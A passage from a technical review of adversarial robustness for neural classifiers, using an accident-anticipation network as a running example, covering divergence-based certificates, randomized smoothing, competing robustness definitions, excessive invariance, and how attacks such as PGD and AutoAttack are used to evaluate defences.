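If the top two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, their harmonic mean is 0.311, the expression in brackets is 0.722, and the limit is about 0.325. With two classes and α = 2, the formula simplifies to −log(4p(1 − p)). The limit is then 0.059 for an accident probability of 0.62, but only 0.0004 for 0.51. As with mean squared error, a fixed limit cannot guarantee that nearly tied decisions stay the same.

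The condition comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018). A lemma in the paper gives the smallest possible divergence if the top class has changed. In the example with 0.7 and 0.2, the closest case is a tie in which the two leading classes each have probability 0.431 and the remaining classes share 0.138, giving a divergence of exactly 0.325.

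That tie shows that the published theorem has an error. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, pointed out that the theorem fails when the divergence equals the limit, and replaced "at most" with "less than". They conclude that the top class must change at equality, which is slightly too strong. At that point, Li and colleagues' lemma no longer rules out a change, but it doesn't show that one must occur. The tie is still a valid counterexample, because the predicted class then depends on how the software breaks ties.

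A second, more consequential problem is that Rényi divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Li and colleagues put the perturbed distribution first, whereas Hu and colleagues' definition puts the clean one first. Kurek and colleagues also swap the order when quoting the lemma in their proof. Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the perturbed ones are 0.44, 0.47 and 0.09. The top class has changed, yet the divergence with the clean distribution first is only 0.27, well below the limit of 0.325. With the distributions in that order, the correct limit is about 0.244.

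The theorem still holds if the divergence limit applies around every input, including the perturbed ones, because we can then swap the two inputs and bound the divergence in the other order. Someone who checks the limit only around a list of recorded images cannot make this swap, and should put the perturbed distribution first in the divergence.

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of classes. This distance is the same in both directions, so the order of the distributions does not matter. With top probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the top class cannot change as long as the distance stays below 0.25. The proof's formula guarantees this for a Rényi divergence of up to about 0.127, which is less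 than half the original limit.

### How noise can enforce the condition

None of this shows that a given network meets the divergence limit. Li and colleagues enforce the limit by adding random Gaussian noise to the input before classification. For two inputs a distance R apart and noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence between the two noisy inputs is αR²/(2σ²). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) restates the argument and names the principle that completes it, which is that processing two random inputs in the same way can never increase the divergence between them. The limit on the noisy inputs therefore also holds for the outputs of any network.

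In our example, the divergence stays below 0.325 if σ is more than 1.75 times R. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 must be the shares of noisy copies that the network assigns to each class, which Li and colleagues stress are different from the softmax probabilities. More noise makes the inputs harder to distinguish but also causes more misclassifications, so increasing it does not always help. A later section covers this and other certification methods.

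Hu and colleagues add a denoising step after the noise and give a minimum for the noise variance σ². Their published theorem requires σ² to be at least the larger of two expressions, one for the explanation and one for the prediction. Kurek and colleagues print the inequality reversed in both their restatement and their revised version, so that σ² must be at most the larger expression. This contradicts their own proof, which derives that σ² must exceed the first expression for a stable explanation and the second for a stable prediction, and therefore must exceed the larger of the two. The reversed inequality also cannot be right because a variance of zero would satisfy it, and every ordinary vision transformer would then count as faithful without added noise.

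### Which properties imply which

Casadio and colleagues compare standard robustness (prediction stability) and the stricter Lipschitz robustness, both discussed in the previous section, with two properties that refer to the true label. Classification robustness requires the true class to keep the highest score under every perturbation within the radius. Strong classification robustness requires the true class's probability to stay above a fixed value η, for example 0.52. The table also includes decision stability, which Ngnawé and colleagues call ε-robustness, and latent stability.

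| Property | Requirement within the radius | Guarantee for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class keeps the highest score | Correct and unchanged |
| Strong classification robustness | The true class's probability stays above η | Correct and unchanged if η is at least 0.5 |
| Decision stability | The predicted class stays the same | Unchanged, but possibly wrong |
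| Standard robustness | The output moves by at most δ | Unchanged if the margin is large enough for δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output moves by at most L times the input change | Unchanged if the margin is large enough for Lε |
| Latent stability | The features move by at most a set distance | Unchanged if the margin is large enough for the weights that follow |

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since no permitted input change is larger than ε. The converse fails because standard robustness permits sudden jumps in the output. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* reaches the same conclusion for a drone controller.

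Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness only if η is at least 0.5. With η = 0.4, the true class could have a probability of 0.41 while another class has 0.50. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification robustness at this η either, because with ten classes the true class can have the highest probability at only 0.3.

Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. In a two-class problem, a drop in the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 is a large change in the output, but the decision remains correct. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is a small change, but it makes the decision wrong.

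Casadio and colleagues' measurements show how large the difference can be. The table adds classification robustness and a second data set, of traffic signs, to the earlier Marabou results.

| Data and training target | Standard robustness holds | Classification robustness holds |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, standard robustness | 65.8% of images | 2.0% |
| Clothing, Lipschitz robustness | 100% | 34.0% |
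| Traffic signs, standard robustness | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Traffic signs, Lipschitz robustness | 97.0% | 4.5% |

The network with the best stability on traffic signs kept the correct class under every perturbation for fewer than one image in twenty. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, because an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation cannot count as classification-robust. Training for stability can also bring the class scores closer together, so that even a small change alters their order. Marabou cannot handle softmax, so these limits apply to raw scores rather than probabilities. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image, including the networks trained for it.

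A stability limit therefore has to be paired with a margin. According to *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026), the correct class keeps the highest score within a radius ε if its lead over each other class is larger than ε times the Lipschitz constant of that lead. With a lead of 1 and a constant of 20, the decision cannot change within any radius below 0.05. The true safe radius may be much larger, because the constant describes the steepest possible change. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that complete verification of networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, is NP-complete, so computing the true radius exactly is often impractical.

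### When the margin reveals a fragile decision

A single run of the network gives the logit margin, but the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label is very hard to compute. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin can serve as a proxy for this distance. They call a network margin-consistent if an input with a larger logit margin is always farther from the nearest input with a different label.

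A simple fragility detector applies a cutoff to the network's logit margin. Provably, a cutoff that perfectly separates fragile decisions from robust ones exists for every perturbation radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely the logit margin tracks this distance in image classifiers trained to resist attacks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They estimated the distance for 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. In most networks, distance and logit margin were strongly correlated, with a Kendall correlation, the measure the paper proposes, of up to 0.86. At that value, the two rankings agree on the order of about 93% of all pairs. Two networks had clearly weaker correlations, and their logit margins were much poorer detectors. The team trained a small additional model to estimate a better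 score from those networks' features.

A small Lipschitz constant ensures only that an input's logit margin is at most the constant times its distance from the decision boundary. This is not enough to make a network margin-consistent, because an input farther from the boundary can still have a smaller margin. With a constant of 1, for example, the bound allows one input to be 1 unit from the boundary with a margin of 0.9 and another to be 2 units away with a margin of 0.3.

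These results provide a useful warning signal but no guarantee for an individual input. The attack can miss a smaller harmful change, so the true distance may be shorter than the estimate. Ngnawé and colleagues also restrict the idea to robustly trained networks, because nearly every input to a fragile network is close to a change of label, and distance then does little to distinguish one input from another. A large margin in CRASH, for example, would not by itself show that a warning is robust.

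### Identical clean features, different robustness

Alqithami proves that clean features and logits alone do not determine the safe radius. The proof uses four points in a square, two per class, and a family of small networks. In the simplest network, the boundary between the classes runs down the middle, 0.25 from each point. The others add a narrow spike to one feature, starting exactly at each point. The features at the point do not change, but a tiny step to the side flips the predicted class. We can make this step as small as we like by narrowing the spike.

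All these networks have perfect accuracy, the same clean features and the same logit gap of 1.96. If one served as the reference model for another, both consistency distances would be zero on the four points. Yet one network withstands input changes of almost 0.25, while another fails at 0.001. Consistency on a set of clean inputs therefore does not guarantee stability near them. Measuring latent stability reveals the difference, because the 0.001 change moves the second network's features by almost 2, about twice their tolerance of 0.98.

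The same distinction matters for neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in classifier training. The features of each class contract towards their average, the class averages spread out at equal angles, and the weights of the last layer align with them. This arrangement looks ideal for robust decisions. All pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, so the logit margin is proportional to the latent tolerance. If there are ten classes and the averages have length 1, any two averages are about 1.49 apart, and a feature vector at a class average can move almost 0.75 in any direction before the predicted class changes.

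But this tolerance applies to the features, and a small change in the image may move them much farther. Alqithami summarises work by Su and colleagues, who found that small attacks disrupt the regular arrangement in networks without robust training, while in robust networks the features of clean and attacked images remained aligned. Alqithami also trained image classifiers with a penalty that makes each class more compact relative to the distance between classes. Their accuracy was close to zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. Even when clean features are compact, it is therefore still necessary to test how far attacks move them.

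### If the encoder were perfectly stable

Ideally, perturbations would not change the latent representation at all. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) analyses this case for world models, which are networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will change after an action. An encoder turns the camera image into a latent representation, and a predictor uses it to compute the next latent representation. The paper divides all possible images into cells, each containing one clean image and its perturbed versions. A perfectly robust encoder gives all images in a cell the same representation, which differs from that of every other cell.

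When the latent stability limit is zero, the predictor receives the same input whether or not the image is perturbed. If it is right on all clean images, it is also right on all perturbed ones. By the same reasoning, a classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

Rathbun and colleagues also prove a converse. If the encoder gives the same features to perturbed versions of two scenes that require different predictions, no predictor using those features can be right about both. In accident anticipation, if the encoder made a dangerous scene indistinguishable from a harmless one, changing the final layers would not let the system warn about only the dangerous one.

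The experiments support this. Training the predictor on attacked images improved robustness little or not at all and reduced performance on clean images. Training the encoder to keep the features of attacked images close to those of the clean originals worked much better. In three simulated control tasks, attacks caused one world model to rate the wrong plan above the right one in 90%, 63% and 77% of cases. Retraining the encoder this way reduced those rates to 15%, 13% and 7%.

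A perfectly robust encoder is an idealisation, because its cells cover the whole image space and share boundaries. The features would have to jump at each boundary, but an ordinary neural network computes a continuous function. A continuous encoder can be constant only within separate regions around the clean images, with gaps between them where the features change. In real encoders, the features also change within the permitted radius. For Cosmos 3, the largest world model in the study, retraining reduced the squared shift in the features under attack from 81% to 36% of the squared distance between the original scene and the attacker's target. With a remaining shift of that size, the decision again depends on the margin and the direction of the shift.

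## Can the criteria conflict with each other or with the truth?

Wang and colleagues criticize CRASH for changing too much under noise, but they require the new network both to stay close to CRASH and to change little under noise. A network that closely matches an unstable model everywhere will also be unstable, so these two requirements conflict.

### Copying an unstable reference model

Suppose noise within the radius moves the reference model's accident probability for a frame from 0.2 to 0.8. The new network must stay within γ₁ of the reference on both the clean and the noisy frame, and its own output may move by at most γ₂. We can then get from 0.2 to 0.8 in three steps: from the reference's clean output to the new network's clean output, on to the new network's noisy output, and back to the reference's noisy output. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is never longer than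 this detour:

|f₀(x) − f₀(x + δ)| ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₁ = 2γ₁ + γ₂

The reference's output moved by 0.6, so if γ₂ is 0.1, γ₁ must be at least 0.25. When γ₁ is 0.25, the new network has to output 0.45 for the clean frame and 0.55 for the noisy one, so the noise still sets off an alarm with a threshold of 0.5. With a stricter γ₁ of 0.05, the new network's output must move by at least 0.5, almost as much as the reference's.

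As in the previous section, we have to add the limits as distances, not as squared errors. If we added their squares, we would get 0.135, which is less than the reference's squared change of 0.36, and wrongly conclude that no network could meet the limits.

The same holds in the latent space. If noise moves the reference's features from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.9), the Euclidean distance is about 0.85. If both latent properties have a limit of 0.2, the three steps cover at most 0.6, so no network can satisfy both.

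All this assumes that consistency also applies to the noisy input. The SECURE definition covers "any" input, which includes noisy features if they belong to the set of allowed inputs, but the training loss compares the two networks only on clean input. If consistency is required only on clean input, the new network can output 0.2 for the clean frame and 0.25 for the noisy one, even though the reference jumps to 0.8. A designer would probably want this, but the definition would have to limit consistency to clean inputs explicitly.

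### Inherited mistakes

None of the four inequalities contains the true label, so a network that always outputs 0.1 meets all four if its reference is a copy of itself. With a competent reference, the danger is that the new network inherits the reference's mistakes.

Suppose a clip ends in a crash, but the reference model's accident probability never exceeds 0.10. With γ₁ at 0.05, the new network can reach at most 0.15 on the clean clip, and with γ₂ at 0.05, at most 0.20 under any permitted noise, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 cannot go off. Correcting the mistake would require a γ₁ of at least 0.40, which would also allow large disagreements on every other clip. Under strict consistency, the new network can correct the reference only where the reference is already close to the threshold, so the confident mistakes remain. If CRASH is the reference, there are probably a fair number of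 these, given its average precision of 67.2% on DAD.

Stability can even make a poor classifier worse. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, relates three quantities: the clean accuracy A, the share S of predictions that a given kind of noise leaves unchanged, and the accuracy under that noise. A prediction is correct under noise if it was correct and did not change, or if it was wrong and the noise happened to correct it. With two classes, this gives

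accuracy under noise = A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

Suppose a network classifies only 40% of night-time clips correctly without noise. Raising the share of predictions that stay the same under noise from 70% to 90% lowers its accuracy under noise from 46% to 42%, because noise changes fewer of its wrong answers. If its accuracy without noise is 80%, the same improvement in stability raises its accuracy under noise from 62% to 74%.

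Liu states the formula for any number of classes, provided that neither the data nor the model favours one of them, but this condition is not enough. With two classes, the formula is correct if noise is equally likely to change right and wrong predictions; otherwise it can fail. For example, if noise changed all of the model's wrong predictions and none of its right ones, accuracy under noise would be 100% whatever the clean accuracy.

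### Three ways to count an error

Whether a classifier has failed on a perturbed input depends on what we compare its answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions:

- **Prediction change:** the answer differs from the classifier's answer to the original input.
- **Corrupted instance:** the answer differs from the true label of the original input.
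- **Error region:** the answer differs from the true label of the perturbed input.

Suppose the original clip shows an empty lane, so the right answer is "no accident". A change within the radius adds a pedestrian stepping into the car's path, and the right answer becomes "accident". The table shows which of the four possible pairs of answers satisfy each definition.

| Answer to the original clip | Answer to the changed clip | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
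|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | No accident | Fine | Fine | Error |
| No accident | Accident | Error | Error | Fine |
| Accident | Accident | Fine | Error | Fine |
| Accident | No accident | Error | Fine | Error |

Two of the three definitions count an error for the network in the second row, which is right both times, but not for the network in the first row, which misses the pedestrian.

Prediction stability follows the first definition, although it limits the change in probability rather than in the label. Robust accuracy usually follows the second, because benchmarks score attacked images against their original labels. According to Diochnos and colleagues, the second and third definitions coincide if no permitted change alters the right answer. The first coincides with them only if the classifier is also right on the original inputs. Only the error-region definition guarantees that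 a counted failure is a real mistake, but applying it requires knowing the right answer for the perturbed input.

Measuring robustness by how easily a classifier's answer changes can rank an inaccurate classifier above a perfect one. Diochnos and colleagues study classifiers of random strings of zeros and ones, and measure robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip. Suppose the right answer is "true" exactly when the first two bits are both 1. By their formula, a classifier that follows this rule perfectly changes its answer after 1.25 flips on average. A classifier that says "true" only when the first 20 bits are all 1 is wrong on about a quarter of all strings, but changing its answer takes 10 flips on average because it almost always says "false".

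The worse classifier is eight times as robust as the perfect one when robustness is measured by prediction change. The perfect classifier is infinitely robust under the error-region definition because it classifies every string correctly, whereas an attacker needs only about one flip on average to reach a string that the worse classifier gets wrong.

### When a small change should change the answer

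A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the right answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an invertible network, which turns each image into a vector from which it can reconstruct the image exactly. Only the first entries of the vector, the logits, determine the classification. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining entries of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first.

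This worked on handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and on photographs from ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A search for images with nearly matching logits revealed the same weakness in the larger ResNet-152.

The changes in these pictures are far larger than any sensible perturbation radius, so they do not count against prediction stability. But they matter for the latent properties, because they show that two pictures with completely different content can have a latent distance of zero between them.

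Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the training labels but not for using all of it. In one test, they added a single pixel to each training digit in a position that revealed its class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel, although the digits were clearly visible. The team then trained the invertible network with an additional loss that discourages it from leaving information about the class in the ignored entries. This reduced its error rate in the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

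Training for stability can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to excessive invariance than ordinary ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied this in detail, using changes within the radius that the classifiers were supposed to withstand.

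Their program took an MNIST digit, searched for a similar-looking training image of a different digit, and shifted the pixels of the first towards the second as far as the radius allowed, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

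| Largest change per pixel | Automatic alterations that succeeded | Manual alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team then checked how often networks agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. With changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of these images, while a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. Both had 99% accuracy on the original digits.

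A proof of robustness did not ensure agreement with human labels. One of the networks was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 manually altered images, its agreement with the human labels fell to 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but it measures accuracy against the original labels, and people thought many of those no longer fit the altered images. The 12% is a worst case, since a person designed those images to change the label.

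Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test set contains few images close to the border between two digits. On such data, a network can rely on crude features that are hard to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue to an 8 and remains one after large changes to the image, but it has little to do with whether a figure really is an 8.

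### Why no single radius fits

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the conflict to the distance measure. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, we could classify any image perfectly by taking one example per class and giving the image the class of the closest example, so constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Without an aligned distance, a network can still react to larger, harmless changes if the radius is small, and a large radius forces it to ignore some changes that matter.

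Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 10 by 20 pixels of a 1280 by 720 video frame and changes each of their colour values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean norm of this change is about 12. Noise that shifts every colour value in the frame by 0.007, which is barely visible, has about the same norm. A network that is stable within this radius therefore has to ignore the pedestrian as well as the noise.

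The maximum norm distinguishes these two cases, because the pedestrian's change has size 0.5 and the noise only 0.007. But a change that is small in the maximum norm can still alter what an image appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern with changes of at most 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

The risk is harder to judge for SECURE, because its perturbations apply to the features that CRASH computes from each frame. A new pedestrian adds a whole feature vector, which would probably exceed the radius of 0.01, but subtler signs of danger, such as brake lights coming on, might stay within it. Wang and colleagues do not report which changes in a scene fall within the radius.

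### Letting the output follow the truth

The right probability can also vary within the radius even when the right label stays the same. Suppose the true accident probability is 0.30 for one frame and 0.40 for a nearly identical one in which the car ahead is slightly closer. A perfect model would output these values and so violate a stability limit of 0.05. The outputs of any model that meets the limit differ by at most 0.05, while the true values differ by 0.10, so by the triangle inequality the model must be off by at least 0.025 on one of the frames. If the true probabilities were 0 and 1, it would be off by at least 0.475 on one of them.

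Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, find the same flaw in the usual robust error, which compares the model's probabilities at the worst perturbed input with the true probabilities at the clean input. Even a model that outputs the true probabilities scores badly wherever those probabilities vary within the radius. They propose the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model's probabilities with the true ones at the same perturbed input. SCORE still uses the worst perturbed input, but a model that is right everywhere scores zero.

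For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, Pang and colleagues prove that

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where R is the usual robust error and C is the average, over all inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Reducing R helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit. Once R falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, and the model becomes smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional experiment with known probabilities, C was about 0.12, and SCORE did start to rise when R reached roughly that value.

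Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs or dashcam clips, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues instead reduce an upper limit on it by replacing the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, with squared error. When they did this on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a training method that balances clean accuracy against stability, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%. These results support using squared error as a training loss, but they do not show that the model's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

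SECURE also uses squared error, but its stability condition still penalises every change in the output, including changes that match a change in the truth. Pang and colleagues allow the true probabilities to vary within the radius but assume that the most likely class stays the same. The altered digits violate that assumption, so their evaluation would also score those images against the wrong label.

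### Do labels and a careful radius solve the problem?

A defender of the four properties could reply that nobody trains on them alone. Wang and colleagues add CRASH's own loss, which uses the true labels, and keep the radius small.

The labels rule out a constant network and can pull the new network away from the reference's mistakes, by an amount that depends on the weights of the loss terms. Suppose the reference outputs 0.10 for a single frame from an accident clip, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the new probability plus a weight times the squared gap to the reference. With a weight of 1, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.76, which sets off the alarm, but raising the weight to 50 moves the minimum to 0.16, so the new network repeats the reference's mistake.

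Training on labels also does little to ensure correct predictions on inputs between the recorded examples. The label-trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested were almost perfect on clean digits but misclassified the altered ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with human judgement more often, though those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

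A smaller radius permits fewer changes that alter the right answer, but the usual radii still allow some. The standard radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per colour value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius, then showed people the attacked images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. A network that agreed with people on these images would score lower as a result. The human study was small, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so the share could be quite different for video.

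*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at the same radius. Some attacks that changed a network's answer from house to road, or from sea to mountain, had a similar effect on human viewers.

Training a network to withstand changes within a small radius can also make it worse at handling larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand changes of 0.2 per pixel were worse than an ordinary network at recognising digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even training with radii below 0.1 made the networks more vulnerable.

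However, robust training may reduce the drastic failures that Jacobsen and colleagues found, even if it adds new ones near the original image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generates altered images that leave a chosen output unit of a network unchanged. People recognised these images significantly more often when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than from a standard one, which suggests that robust training had made the changes the network ignores more like those that people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to produce images with different correct labels but similar logits in robust networks.

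The match with human perception is still far from complete. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports marked differences between human judgements and those of ImageNet networks trained to withstand changes of 4/255. The study used existing networks that differed in many ways, so its results don't establish whether robust training caused the differences. They do show that a good robustness score can't replace a direct comparison of a network's answers with people's.

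## How can consistency and stability be measured?

Consistency is easier to measure than stability. For a recorded clip, we run the new network and the reference model once each and compare their outputs and features, which gives the exact distances for that clip. Stability concerns every perturbation within the radius, and there are too many to try. Researchers therefore use attacks, which search for a perturbation that breaks the limit; sampling, which estimates how often random perturbations break it; and certificates, which prove that no perturbation within the radius can break it.

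### Searching for a violation

Most attacks build on PGD. It starts at the clean input or a random point nearby and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises a chosen loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves back to the nearest point within the permitted radius if the step went outside it, and repeats. Under the maximum norm, each step changes every input value by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether the value goes up or down.

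In the earlier two-feature example, the logit for "accident" is 20 × (first feature − second feature). Suppose the input is (0.53, 0.50), the radius is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. To lower the accident probability, PGD lowers the first feature and raises the second. The first step reaches (0.51, 0.52) and reduces the probability from 0.646 to 0.450. The second would reach (0.49, 0.54), which is outside the radius, so PGD moves the input back to (0.50, 0.53), where the probability is 0.354. No permitted input gives a lower probability. In a real network, the gradient changes from step to step, and PGD can fail to get close to the worst case.

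To test a stability limit, we can replace the usual loss, which measures the classifier's error on the true label, with the squared distance between the clean and perturbed outputs or features. This distance is zero at the clean input and cannot be lower anywhere, so its gradient there is also zero, and PGD has to start from a random point to make any progress. With a recurrent network like CRASH, the search should also perturb all the frames of a clip together, because the hidden state carries a disturbance from one frame to the next.

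Running the network on the perturbed input confirms any violation that an attack finds. If the attack finds none, either the limit holds or the attack was too weak. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained classifiers to produce similar logits for an image and an attacked version of it. They added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits to the usual loss, which is very close to penalising violations of prediction stability. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

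Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model and measured 0.6% accuracy. Their attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. They still used PGD, but ran their own version for up to 1,000 steps. The released evaluation code used 20 by default, and raising this to 100 already reduced accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues found that the training sometimes made the loss bumpier around an image, so PGD needed more steps to find a harmful perturbation, but it still found one.

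Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may therefore come from different networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models, so their before-and-after figures describe the same networks. They also tested two methods from the same paper that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of different clean images similar, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy on MNIST digits under three versions of the PGD attack, each of which could change a pixel by up to 0.3.

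| Training method | 40 small steps, one start | 200 larger steps, one start | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Adversarial logit pairing held up here, so the method is not worthless. But on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6% accuracy under attack. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, left logit squeezing at 54.1% on MNIST, below the first PGD result but far above 5.0%. Switching to SPSA would have raised suspicion without revealing how fragile the network was.

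The same thing could happen with SECURE, whose training also penalises the changes that an attack finds. A network can lower that penalty by becoming more stable, or by making harmful perturbations harder for that attack to find. Reusing the training attack for evaluation does not show which of these happened.

### Stronger attacks and more than one radius

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In one CIFAR-10 model this happened for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely worked. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, gave a much more accurate estimate of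 its robustness.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. A loss introduced alongside it divides the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves this ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on each of the two losses with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it can work when the gradients are useless. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

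AutoAttack does not transfer directly to accident anticipation. The loss it introduces needs at least three classes, and the targeted variant it uses needs four, whereas a network with only the classes "accident" and "no accident" has two logits. The difference between those logits is a natural substitute, but anyone who reports an "AutoAttack" result for such a network should explain what they changed.

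A result at one radius can also mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks that find the smallest harmful change for each input, which gives robust accuracy at every radius at once. Moving away from the customary Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. For an accident network, the equivalent would be the smallest perturbation that sets off or silences the alarm in each clip.

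Scionis and colleagues also point out that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. They compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks, which reveals weak attacks, although the true worst case may be worse than anything in the pool.

Some warning signs are easy to check. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models for misleading gradients before running its attacks, partly by comparing attacks that use the network's internals with attacks that do not. The attack code also needs checking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on off-the-shelf implementations without validating them, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work.

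### Attacking the latent representation

An attack can target the internal features directly. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source image to bring its features at a chosen layer as close as possible to those of an unrelated guide image, without changing any colour value by more than 10/255. The result still looked like the source to a person.

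The first test used 100 random image pairs from ImageNet and a deep layer of the CaffeNet network. The network never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and in 95% of cases it assigned it to the guide's class, although the search had not used class labels. In a larger test with more than 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

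The altered features also looked ordinary. In 71 of 100 sampled pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest training images in feature space. A monitor that checks for unusual features would probably miss such an attack, because the features are typical of a real image, even though they don't match the image being classified.

These networks date from the early 2010s and were trained without robust training, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the procedure still applies. To test latent stability in general, we would maximise the distance from the clean features in any direction. Using a guide makes the test more specific. With a dangerous clip as the source and an empty road as the guide, the test would measure how close a small disturbance to the clip can bring its features to those of the empty road.

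### Estimating how often a limit breaks

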